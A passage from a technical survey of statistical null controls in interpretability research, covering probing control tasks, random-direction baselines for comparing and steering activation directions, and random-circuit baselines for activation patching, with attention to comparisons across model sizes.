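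Hewitt and Liang's control task produces higher held-out scores because the same words occur in both training and test sentences. Its maximum score is the share of test words whose types occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Wider hidden states probably make the labels easier to memorise. If a word's activation hardly changed with context, a probe would in effect have to fit one random label per word type, and Cover's theorem would apply to the number of types instead of the number of examples.

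*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs but doesn't mention that each word type keeps the same label. A researcher who followed this description and scored held-out words would get a control accuracy near chance for every probe, so the linear probe and the 1,000-unit probe on ELMo would seem equally selective.

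### Shuffles that preserve position

A held-out null can also exceed 50% when the labels follow a pattern unrelated to the property. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning and copied them, one at a time, into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They recorded whether the answer became correct, then used a probe to predict this outcome from the state alone.

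States early in the reasoning produce correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by estimating a state's position. To control for this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. This preserved the success rate at each position but removed the link between labels and particular questions. The average AUROC over 25 tasks was as follows.

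| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Difference | 0.284 | 0.263 |

An unrestricted shuffle would have given a control score of about 0.50, increasing the probe's margin over the control by 0.05 on Llama and 0.03 on Qwen. Position therefore explains little of the average result, though the correction matters where the probe is weak. On the causal judgement task, the Qwen probe scored 0.524, only 0.042 above its control.

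Mehrafarin and Konstas choose the penalty on the probe's weights by cross-validation on the real labels, then use the same penalty for the control. This penalty may be too strong or too weak for the shuffled labels, and the mismatch could differ from model to model, which could affect comparisons across sizes.

### Disagreement about control tasks

The control task assumes that only the probe can learn random tags, since the model has never seen them. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the same control task on GPT-2 small with trained weights and with random weights. They compared two ordinary probes with their own method, which trains a short sequence of input vectors to make GPT-2 itself output the tag. The table gives accuracies in percent.

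| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, control tags | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Control accuracy fell in every row when the weights were random, so it depends on how easily a probe can recognise words from the activations as well as on the probe itself. The methods rank in opposite orders under the two nulls. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained network but learned the least on the random network.

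The untrained layer in the ELMo study had a higher control accuracy than the trained ones, about 76% compared with 71% and 65%. The GPT-2 result differs, probably because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings, while Li and colleagues reset every parameter of GPT-2.

Selectivity can be lower in a larger model even if that model represents parts of speech just as well. Suppose a small model scores 95% on real tags and 60% on control tags, and a large model scores 97% and 80%. Selectivity drops from 35 to 17 points, but this may only be because the large model keeps word identity in a form that is easier to read. Reusing the small model's control accuracy would give the large model a selectivity of 37 points and hide the drop. Running the control on each model reveals the drop but does not establish its cause.

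In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their "online" version, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, which takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5, bits per tag. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a label predicted correctly with high confidence needs almost none. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far before encoding each new block, until the dataset ends. The total code is shorter when the probe can learn a regularity from few examples than when it has to memorise labels one by one.

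On ELMo's word-embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on control tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. The description length was still much shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the control tags. On the first recurrent layer, the gap widened to 96 kilobits against 515. Description length therefore shows that the real tags are easier to learn even where selectivity does not.

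Voita and Titov also found that code lengths were stable across ten probe designs, with hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. All ten probes used the same ELMo activations, so the result doesn't show that code lengths are comparable between models of different widths. The first block contains about 950 labels. A linear probe on hidden states of width 4,096 can fit that many perfectly, whatever the labels are, and may then predict the next block badly. The early blocks could therefore take more bits to encode with a wide model, for reasons unrelated to the property being probed.

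Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that control tasks don't suit their experiment. Their linear probes predict how often a given letter occurs in a word, using activations from models of two to nine billion parameters. No word appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, so memorising answers doesn't help at test time. A control task that gave each word a random label would therefore yield chance accuracy, and selectivity would add no information beyond the raw score.

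The argument holds for whole words, but Datta and colleagues call memorisation impossible in general. Their word-level probes read the last token of each word, and different words can share that token. A probe that counts the letter "s" could learn that words ending in "ness" usually contain at least two. Assigning each final token a random count, and using the same count in the training and test sets, would measure how much this shortcut contributes.

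Unseen words can also distort selectivity. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks probes while Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B train. On tasks about the frequency of short word sequences, the control probe couldn't predict unseen word types, and selectivity was higher than the real probe's score. Since selectivity is the real probe's score minus the control probe's, the control score must have been negative, which can happen when the score is variance explained. Setting negative control scores to zero would stop the control probe's errors from inflating selectivity in this way.

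In the same study, control scores barely changed during training, so selectivity rose and fell almost exactly with the raw score. Using raw scores instead of selectivity changed the paper's conclusion about timing for only one property in each model. A single control may therefore be enough for checkpoints of one model, whose width never changes, but this result doesn't show that it is enough for models of different widths.

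### Ways to equalise probes across widths

The most direct way to control for width is to project every model's activations to the same number of dimensions. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning, reduced 10,752 features to the 128 principal components with the most variance, which kept 52.7% of the variance at one middle layer. The probe would miss a property encoded in the other 47.3%. If larger models spread their variance over more directions, 128 components keep less of it, which puts those models at a disadvantage. A random projection doesn't favour high-variance directions, but it mixes all directions together and makes weak signals harder to separate.

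Choosing a weight penalty for each model avoids a hard cut. For a linear probe trained on squared error with penalty α, the effective number of free weights is

λ₁/(λ₁ + α) + … + λ_d/(λ_d + α),

where the λ's are the eigenvalues of XᵀX, with one row of X per centred activation. A direction with a λ much larger than α counts as almost one weight, and a direction with a much smaller λ as almost none. Take a model of width 4,096 with 100 directions at λ = 9α and the rest at λ = α/999. The probe behaves as if it had 90 + 4 = 94 weights. A penalty tuned for accuracy won't make this number equal across models, however, and it suppresses any property that a model encodes in low-variance directions.

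Researchers can also keep the number of probe parameters the same across model widths, but this severely restricts probes on wide models. With 45 labels, a linear probe at width 768 has 34,560 weights and can use 45 directions of the activations. A probe at width 4,096 must have rank 8 to have about as many weights, so it can use only eight directions. Giving both probes the same rank seems fairer, although the wide one then has more parameters.

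Increasing the training data in proportion to width keeps the number of examples per dimension constant, which also keeps the probe's capacity to fit random labels constant. It also addresses estimation error that no shuffled-label null detects. Suppose the averages of two classes lie two standard deviations apart in both a narrow and a wide model, and all features are independent with equal variance. With unlimited data, a mass-mean probe would classify 84% of new examples correctly. With 1,600 examples, the expected accuracy is about 79% at width 768 but 70% at width 4,096, because each dimension adds error to the estimated direction. The held-out null is 50% at both widths, so subtracting it doesn't remove the gap. The wide model would need about 8,500 examples to reach 79%. Real activations vary along fewer dimensions, so the loss is probably smaller in practice.

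A larger training set covers more word types, which raises the highest achievable accuracy on the control task, so researchers have to rerun the control with the enlarged set. It also gives the wide model's probe more chances to learn a difficult rule, which can be mistaken for a better representation.

### What happens to size trends

Li and Kim provide one of the broadest recent comparisons across model sizes that uses a separate null for each model. They tested whether activations separate grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they fit mass-mean probes to examples from linguistics papers and tested them on 67 sets of sentences from a separate benchmark. Each set covers one grammatical construction. They count a probe as successful if it beats the same model's shuffled-label probes significantly and by at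 least five percentage points.

The share of successful probes ranged from 13.4% in the smallest model to 94.0% in the largest, and parameter count was its best predictor. Li and Kim based the five-point margin on a further control, in which they ran probes on the token just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where there is nothing to detect. The accuracies of these probes ranged from 2.6 points below the null to 1.7 points above it.

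The probes' capacity to memorise can't easily explain this trend, because the probes are simple, the test sentences are new, and a fixed set of 1,600 training sentences should, if anything, hurt probes on the wider models. But shuffling the labels can't show whether larger models learned more grammar or whether wider vectors carry more information about a sentence even without training.

Research on predicting human data has tested that second explanation. These studies use regression to predict people's reading times or brain recordings from a model's activations on the same text. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) found a correlation of 0.95 between the logarithm of model size and brain alignment, which is how well the activations predict brain recordings. The increase can still be small, as with LLaMA, which scored 0.220 with 13 billion parameters and 0.227 with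 33 billion. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, lists a study in which larger hidden states made predictions worse when the model hadn't improved.

A regression on hidden states has more predictors when the model is wider. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, measured this effect with untrained Pythia models, whose vectors have 512 to 5,120 dimensions. Predictions of held-out data improved with size on four of five datasets. Shuffled labels would have given chance-level predictions at every width, because shuffling breaks the link between text and response. Using an untrained network leaves that link intact, and its activations still reflect features such as sentence length and position. Wider networks provide more random combinations of these features for the regression to use.

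Lin and colleagues then compared each trained model with the untrained model of the same width. Training contributed less as models grew, and on most datasets it contributed nothing by a few billion parameters. They had earlier found a significant rise with size on three of the five datasets in a separate set of 25 trained models, but without this comparison.

The reversal may overstate the case against large models. If human responses are noisy, there is a limit to how well any regression can predict them, and an untrained wide model may already come close to it. Training can then add little, however much the model has learned. Small samples are also a concern on one brain dataset, where the regressions had only about 308 or 195 training sentences per person. That is fewer than the dimensions of even the smallest model, so the regressions could fit the training data exactly at every model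 size. The reading-time datasets provide firmer evidence because they are far larger, with up to 385,000 training points.

AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) instead held the number of features equal. According to Lin and colleagues, the 2025 study selected a fixed number of units from each whole network, using a method that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain, and found that prediction did not change with size. This result is consistent with Lin and colleagues' view that a larger number of predictors accounts for much of the raw trend, but it doesn't support a decline. A fixed number of units is a smaller fraction of a larger network. If larger models distribute the relevant information over more units, the selection leaves more of it out, which could cancel a real improvement.

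Few probing studies report control-task accuracy for each size in a model family. Mehrafarin and Konstas give control scores for two models of nearly the same size, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* gives them for two sizes of Pythia to study training. It is therefore unknown how fast memorisation of word types grows with width in real language models, or how much of a typical rise in probe accuracy it could explain.

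## Random directions as controls for geometry and steering

A linear probe defines a direction in activation space. Researchers compare these directions, for instance to find out whether a model represents refusal and moral judgement separately, and add them to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The usual null for both is a random direction, and its results can differ between small and large models.

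### Cosines between random directions

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a uniformly random direction and any fixed direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. This is because, if the axes are rotated so that one lies along the fixed direction, the cosine is the random unit vector's coordinate on that axis. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages 1/d. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared 320 random directions in Qwen3-14B with a learned one and found that the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.0141, which is what the formula gives for about 5,000 dimensions.

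Suppose two learned directions have a cosine of 0.05 in each of three models. The table compares this value with two nulls.

| Width | Standard deviation, uniform directions | 0.05 in standard deviations | Standard deviation, 40 effective directions | 0.05 in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.036 | 1.4 | 0.16 | 0.3 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 3.2 | 0.16 | 0.3 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.3 |

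Under the uniform null, about one random pair of directions in six has a cosine at least 0.05 from zero at width 768, compared with about six in a million at width 8,192. A researcher who measures a cosine of 0.05 at both widths could therefore conclude that the two directions become related as models grow, even though the cosine is the same.

The uniform null assumes that unrelated directions are equally likely to point anywhere, but learned directions are not. Many of them are differences between two averages, such as the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones. Even if the model treated both kinds of request the same, the averages would differ through sampling error, which is largest along the directions in which activations vary most. Two meaningless directions computed this way would therefore tend to have large components along those same high-variance directions.

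The participation ratio, which estimates how many directions carry the variance, gives the size of this effect. Let x and y be independent random vectors whose variances along perpendicular axes are λ₁, …, λ_d. The average of (x·y)² is the sum of the squared λ's, and the average squared length of each vector is the sum of the λ's. The typical squared cosine is therefore about

(λ₁² + … + λ_d²) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² = 1/PR,

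and the standard deviation is about 1/√PR. The last two columns of the table assume a ratio of 40 at every width, which makes a cosine of 0.05 unremarkable in all three models. In a real series of models, the ratio could rise or fall with size, and the null would move with it.

### The covariance-matched null

Researchers can draw random directions from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, instead of uniformly. Reblitz-Richardson used this covariance-matched null to compare two directions in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct at the token where refusal is determined. One direction separates refused requests from answered ones, and the other concerns moral judgement. Their cosine similarity was about 0.10. Under the uniform null in 4,096 dimensions, that is 6.4 standard deviations from zero, which would be strong evidence that the directions are related. But the 95th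 percentile of the covariance-matched null was 0.41, so 0.10 is well within the range expected by chance.

The figures don't support Reblitz-Richardson's further claim that the low cosines are a sign that the model actively keeps refusal and judgement apart. With the participation ratio of 14.7 measured at that token, the typical chance cosine is about 0.26, and roughly 30% of unrelated pairs would fall within 0.10 of zero. In Qwen2.5-7B the cosine was 0.32, which isn't especially low against a 95th percentile of 0.42.

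Massive activations can make the covariance-matched null fail too. For example, one dimension of a model's activations might have a standard deviation of 100 while the other 4,095 each have a standard deviation of 1. A random direction drawn to match this covariance typically has a value of about 100 in the first dimension and a combined length of about 64 across the others. Two such directions have a cosine of about 0.71 or −0.71 because both point mostly along the same axis.

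In the activations that Reblitz-Richardson analysed, a single dimension accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, while the largest in OLMo accounted for 1.4%. The 95th percentile of the chance cosine was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama. Hardly any real cosine could exceed such a threshold, so the test can't detect a relationship in these models. The uniform null would instead produce false positives. Two directions in Qwen, built from separate sets of examples about ethics and morality, had a cosine of 0.90, which would be overwhelming evidence of a relationship under the uniform null even though the high-variance dimension alone could produce it.

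This could easily create a false size trend. Reblitz-Richardson cites earlier research in which outlier dimensions emerge as models get larger. If only the larger models in a series had these dimensions, the covariance-matched null would be near its ceiling only in those models, and relationships that the test detects in the smaller models would seem to disappear in the larger ones.

### Repairing the null

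The main fix is to standardise the activations, then recompute both the learned directions and the null. Researchers divide each dimension by its standard deviation on text in the same format, excluding the few tokens that attract most of the attention and carry extreme values. In the invented model, this would give every dimension a standard deviation of 1 and lower the typical chance cosine from 0.71 to 0.016. In Llama-3.1-8B, standardising raised the participation ratio from 1.5 to 89. In OLMo, which has no such outlier dimension, it raised the ratio only from 43 to 94 and didn't change the conclusion, which is some evidence that standardising doesn't create spurious results.

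Standardising gives every dimension equal weight, even one that barely varies, so it can also erase real differences in variance. An alternative is to remove every dimension that holds more than 5% of the variance, but the two methods can disagree. When Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of the refusal direction lies in the subspace associated with moral content, standardising gave 0.20 for refusal and 0.10 for the control directions, so refusal overlapped with the subspace more than the controls did. Removing the outlier dimensions gave 0.21 for refusal and 0.45 to 0.55 for the controls, which reverses that result. Neither null can be trusted in that case, so the recommended response is to measure at another token or with another prompt format.

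The clearest warning sign is a positive control that scores below the null, as happened at OLMo's refusal token. Standardising did not help there, as it lowered the threshold only from 0.557 to 0.52. The cause was the small number of effective directions. It was not an outlier, because the largest dimension held only 0.2% of the variance.

However, a low participation ratio alone does not make a measurement invalid. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, had a ratio of 9.4 at the corresponding token, yet its moral directions scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48. Researchers therefore need to compare the positive control with the null directly at every token position they use. Llama's outlier dominated at the tokens that carry a request's content, but at its refusal token the null was only 0.148, and standardising lowered it to 0.114.

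All this evidence comes from one author's research programme on four models, three of which have seven or eight billion parameters. Reblitz-Richardson demonstrated each failure in only one or two of the models. The results show that these failures occur, but not how common they are or how they depend on model size.

### Four controls for a steering vector

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is a common way to make a steering vector. Researchers take pairs of texts that differ in one behaviour, such as a flattering and an honest answer to the same question. They subtract the activations within each pair and average the differences. To steer the model, they multiply the result by a coefficient and add it to the residual stream as the model answers. If the behaviour changes, the cause may be what the vector represents, or it may be that any large enough disturbance changes what a model writes.

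Researchers use four controls to separate these explanations. The controls differ in what they share with the real intervention.

| Control | What it shares with the real intervention | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random direction | length | any push of this length has the effect |
| Random direction in the main activation subspace | length, and the directions in which activations vary most | any push along high-variance directions has it |
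| Sign-randomised or label-shuffled direction | length, the examples and the extraction procedure | the procedure gives such vectors even without consistent labels |
| Random direction matched on disruption | size of the change in unrelated outputs | the vector only disturbs the model more |

Researchers make a sign-randomised direction by flipping the sign of each pair's difference with probability one half before averaging. To match disruption, they run the model on unrelated prompts with and without steering and measure the KL divergence between the two next-word distributions. They then adjust each random direction's coefficient until it gives the same divergence as the real vector. This adjustment changes only the steering strength, so they can combine it with any of the other three controls.

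Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied three of these controls to seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models of seven to eight billion parameters. Raj chose layers and coefficients on validation data, then fixed 109 settings and tested each against 20 directions per control. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124, compared with less than 0.004 for every control.

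Those averages make the controls look weaker than they are. The next table gives the share of settings in which the real vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the control.

| Model | Uniform, same length | Uniform, matched on disruption | Label-shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95.7% | 91.3% | 95.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 84.4% | 53.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 83.3% | 79.2% |
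| All settings | 96% | 84% | 72% |

Label-shuffled vectors average close to zero because each one is as likely to occur as its opposite. Individual vectors can still have large effects, and in Llama 3.1 the real vector did not beat them in almost half of the settings. Raj's averages also combine settings that push a behaviour up with settings that push it down. If every disturbance moved the model's answers towards fifty-fifty, it would help in one group and hurt in the other, and the average would still be near zero. With only 20 directions per control, the 97.5th percentile is close to the highest value drawn, so Raj treats these shares as descriptive.

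### When the null reproduces the steering vector

Luo and colleagues examined why sign-randomised directions are hard to outperform. They built a vector against sycophancy from 128 pairs in Qwen3-14B and drew 320 directions from each of three null families, all matched on disruption. The real vector raised their score by 4.23.

| Null family | 95th percentile of the effect | Draws above the real vector | Corrected p-value | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
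|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25% |

The last column gives cosines with the real vector. At the chosen threshold of 0.01, the real vector outperforms the first two families but not the third. The four sign-randomised draws that did better than the real vector were near-copies of it, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93.

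The reason lies in how the flipping works. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i and u the direction of their average. The flipped average has a component along u whose standard deviation is the typical size of dᵢ·u divided by √n, where n is the number of pairs. Its total length is about the typical length of dᵢ divided by √n. The √n cancels, and the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

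A = typical size of dᵢ·u / typical length of dᵢ,

where "typical" means the root mean square. If the differences have a length of about 10 and about 6 of it lies along their common direction, A is 0.6, and adding more pairs will not reduce it. In the extreme case where all the differences are identical, every flipped average is the real vector or its opposite.

For the vector in the table, A was 0.606 and the measured standard deviation was 0.577. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, the standard deviation in simulated draws ranged from 0.44 to 0.92 and correlated with A at 0.979. The more consistently a model represents a contrast, the more often the null contains the direction researchers want to test. If larger models represented contrasts more consistently, their steering vectors could fail this test more often because they were cleaner. For the same behaviour, the standard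 deviation had almost the same range across layers in Qwen2.5-7B (0.45 to 0.92) and Qwen3-14B (0.44 to 0.92), but these are only two models from different generations.

Luo and colleagues argue that the comparison can't distinguish the real vector from similar ones, so they recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines with every such null. They don't regret the test or call the p-value invalid. It still holds if flipping the signs would make no difference when there is no effect.

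The uniform null has the opposite weakness, since all its directions are nearly perpendicular to the real vector. When the team grouped all 960 draws by their cosine with the real vector, those near 0.30, or about 70 degrees away, had 73% of its effect, and those near 0.49 had 85%. Beating the uniform null therefore shows that the general orientation matters, but it is weak evidence that the exact direction does. These figures cover one behaviour at one layer of one model, and they pool families of draws that differ in more than their cosines.

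Steering vectors can pass all of these tests. As a positive control, Luo and colleagues steered models to continue English text in French. In both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the vectors beat all three families on the average effect and on the items where steering worked worst. The anti-sycophancy vector failed the worst-item test against every family, so it pushed some items the wrong way. Even the French-steering vectors stopped passing under slightly weaker assumptions about the random signs.

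### One coefficient is not one dose

A comparison of steering across model sizes also needs a common scale for the strength of the push. Raj expresses the dose as

η = (coefficient × length of the steering vector) / typical length of the residual stream vector.

Subtracting each model's random-direction null can't correct for differences in activation length between models, because the random direction is too weak by the same factor as the steering vector. Suppose residual stream vectors have a typical length of 40 in a small model and 200 in a large one. A steering vector of length 5 with a coefficient of 2 adds a vector of length 10 in both, which is 25% of the typical activation length in the small model and 5% in the large one. If this raises the target behaviour by 12 percentage points in the small model and 3 in the large one, while a random direction of the same length raises it by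 2 points and 0, subtracting the null leaves 10 points and 3. The large model still seems much harder to steer, but it would need a coefficient of 10 to receive the same relative dose.

Raj found that η had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the damage to a model's ability to predict ordinary text across 56 settings, which suggests that η measures something real. Reblitz-Richardson found the same scale problem between layers of a single model. In an earlier paper, Reblitz-Richardson had reported a measure of fragility that differed by a factor of 7 to 15 between early and late layers. Correcting for the size of the activations reduced that factor to about 2.

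Equal relative length still doesn't guarantee equal disruption. For a small push c along a direction v, the divergence in the model's outputs is approximately ½c²vᵀFv, where the matrix F describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to movement in each direction. If vᵀFv is 100 times as large for one direction as for another of the same length, the first causes 100 times the divergence at the same coefficient, and researchers would have to reduce its coefficient tenfold to match the second. Most of a uniform random direction's length probably lies along directions that have little effect on the outputs, so a length-matched control would disrupt the model too little. In Raj's study, the pass rate was lower when the controls were matched on disruption (84% compared with 96%), which fits this explanation.

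In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether the next event in a story would be social, meaning that it changes a relationship between characters, and then steered along the probe's direction. They measured steering strength in standard deviations of the model's own activations along that direction. One standard deviation was 1.69 in OLMo-3.1-32B and 0.045 in Gemma-4-31B, so the same strength of 16 shifted activations by a distance of 27 in OLMo but only 0.72 in Gemma.

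Even this adjustment did not equalise the dose. Gemma produced 22 degenerate stories out of 30 in one direction and 29 out of 30 in the other at a strength of 8, a push of only 0.36. OLMo produced at most 2 out of 30 at any strength, up to a push of 54. The two models are almost the same size. If one had been much larger, a researcher could easily have mistaken this difference for an effect of scale.

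Matching on disruption avoids some of these problems, but the result depends on the reference prompts and on how many tokens researchers include. A divergence of 0.1 may also mean something different in a small model with diffuse predictions than in a large one with confident predictions. Researchers can more safely compare whole curves of effect against dose, with a random-direction curve for each model.

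### Random directions that change behaviour

Steering along a random direction can also change a model's output. In the main experiment by Jung and colleagues, OLMo wrote 100 stories under each condition. At a strength of 16, steering towards social events raised their share by 17.1 percentage points, and steering away lowered it by 24.4. At a strength of 32, the rise was 26.1 points and the fall was 32.7. Steering along a random direction of the same length, perpendicular to the probe's direction, also lowered the share at both strengths.

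The disturbance itself could have caused part of the drop under negative steering and reduced the rise under positive steering. If the learned direction pushed equally hard both ways, a general decline of about 3.5 points would account for the difference between the rise and the fall at each strength. The learned direction does have an effect of its own, since stories steered with it differed significantly from the random-direction stories under both positive and negative steering. But the team used only one random direction throughout. Its effect may not be typical, and a single draw can't give a null distribution.

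Reblitz-Richardson found that random directions changed more of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's replies than a learned direction for harmfulness did in one experiment. An earlier test without a random control had steered the model along the harmfulness direction and flipped 23% of its replies between compliance and refusal. The follow-up used 100 requests and 20 random directions, with steering strengths of half and all of the residual stream's typical length. The harmfulness direction flipped no replies at either strength, although it consistently moved the model's preference towards the safe side. The 95th percentile for random directions was 61% of replies flipped at the lower strength and 83% at the higher one, mainly where the model had been close to undecided.

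A flip rate counts any change of answer, so it rises even when a disturbance only scrambles the model's preferences. In comparisons across sizes, a model with many borderline answers can therefore look easy to steer by this measure under any direction, learned or random. The signed change in preference did distinguish the harmfulness direction from the random ones.

### What a random direction can't rule out

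A steering vector can outperform every random direction and still control something other than the intended behaviour. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. Each answer always had the same letter, such as A for taboo and C for expected. They then reassigned the letters and tested the same vectors again. A vector that represents the meaning "expected" should steer the model towards whichever letter now stands for that answer, whereas a vector that represents the letter C should keep steering it towards C.

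With the original letters, steering towards the target changed the model's preference by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale, after subtracting the effect of random directions of the same length. Under the five other assignments of letters to meanings, the effect on the original letter was still 3.0 to 4.1, while the effect on the original meaning ranged from −1.0 to 2.2. Most of the advantage over random directions therefore came from the letter. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length retained 96.3% of the letter effect. However, vectors for judging actions as bad, acceptable or good followed the meaning more than the letter.

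Testing a steering vector in the opposite situation can also show that its meaning has been misread. Luo and colleagues tested anti-sycophancy vectors on facts where the user was wrong and on the same facts where the user was right. With two models and two scores, the steered model resisted mistaken users more in all four combinations. In three of them, it also did worse when the user was right, which suggests that the vector made the model contradict people in general. A random direction would not have revealed this, because it doesn't test another explanation of what the vector means.

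### Random-direction nulls at two model sizes

Few experiments apply random-direction nulls to more than one size within a model family. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, did so for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, along with two other models. Lu asked whether probes for correct answers actually detect the model's own opinion of its answers. Lu fitted one direction for correctness and one for self-judgement, then tested both on correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses.

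Lu used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well each direction ranked the responses by the property it was meant to track. The table shows the score for self-judgement minus the score for correctness. Lu fitted the directions on maths questions and tested them on film questions, then did the reverse.

| Model | Maths to films | Films to maths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.42 | 0.57 |
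| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Lu compared each of the eight values with two nulls, one made by shuffling the labels and one by replacing the fitted directions with random ones of similar length. The observed value was above the null's 95% range in all 16 comparisons. Arbitrary directions therefore wouldn't produce the self-judgement result in any of the four models.

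The range of this null has to be estimated separately for each model, even though it doesn't narrow with width as the cosine null does. Let d be the model's width, δ the distance between the average activations of the two groups of responses, and S the square root of the total variance within them. Along a random direction, the gap between the groups is typically about δ/√d and the standard deviation within them is about S/√d. The √d cancels, so the groups typically lie about δ/S standard deviations apart, whatever the width. If δ/S is 0.1, 95% of random directions have an AUROC between about 0.45 and 0.55. If it is 0.3, the range is about 0.34 to 0.66. Two models of equal width can therefore have very different nulls, as can two token positions in one model. This calculation assumes that no small set of directions dominates the variance, and massive activations would make the range harder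 to predict.

The two Qwen models show no size trend. From 7 to 14 billion parameters, one score falls by 0.03 and the other rises by 0.26. The three models with seven or eight billion parameters differ from one another by up to 0.31 on the first score and 0.20 on the second. Scores would rise or fall between any two models even if size had no effect. Each model is also tested on conflicts from its own answers, so the questions and the mix of errors change with the model.

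The steering studies leave the same gap, partly because some deliberately used models of similar size. Raj did so to keep parameter count from driving the results, and Jung and colleagues kept their models between 24 and 32 billion parameters for a similar reason. An experiment on size would need at least four or five models from one family. For each model, researchers would measure the length of the residual stream vectors and the participation ratio at the steering layer. They would then plot the effects of the learned vector and of a few hundred random directions against the disruption each causes. If the difference between the two curves grew with model size at the same level of disruption, neither the steering coefficient nor model width could easily explain it.

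## Random circuits and random networks as controls for causal claims

Besides steering, researchers intervene on activations to support the more specific claim that a small set of a model's components carries out a particular task. The natural null is a set of components chosen at random, but a large model has many more such sets than a small one, and it isn't obvious which of them make a fair comparison.

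### Circuits and activation patching

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token position separately. All heads and MLPs read from and write to the residual stream, so each can use the output of any component in an earlier layer. Researchers treat the components as nodes and these connections as edges. A circuit is a set of edges from input to output that is thought to carry out a task.

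In the much-studied indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model given "Anna and Tom went to the market, and Tom gave a pear to" should continue with "Anna". Researchers measure the model's performance by the logit difference, its raw score for "Anna" minus its raw score for "Tom".

To test a circuit, researchers run the model with every edge outside the circuit disabled. Zero ablation sets the activations passing along those edges to zero. Token replacement swaps in activations saved from a run on a corrupted sentence with other names. Inserting saved activations like this is called activation patching. The circuit is faithful if the output stays close to the full model's. Researchers also run the reverse test, disabling the circuit and checking whether the rest of the model can still do the task.

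### More heads and more false positives

Researchers often begin searching for a circuit by patching one attention head at a time and keeping the heads with a large effect. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25. The values in the table are calculated, not measured, and assume that no head is involved in the task and that the heads' scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

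| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 | 1,200 |
| Expected highest score | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Expected number of heads above 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Chance of any false head, with a cut-off set to give 5% in GPT-2 small | 5% | 35% |
| Edges between components | 32,491 | 2,235,025 |

A cut-off of 2.6 chosen on the small model would therefore admit five or six irrelevant heads in the large one, and a researcher could conclude that larger models use more heads for the task. This is the same problem as with the best match over layer pairs, and it is worse for edges because their number grows roughly with the square of the number of components. The edge counts include three edges for each connection into a head, since a head has three separate inputs. Real heads have correlated scores with a different distribution, so the actual numbers will differ from those in the table.

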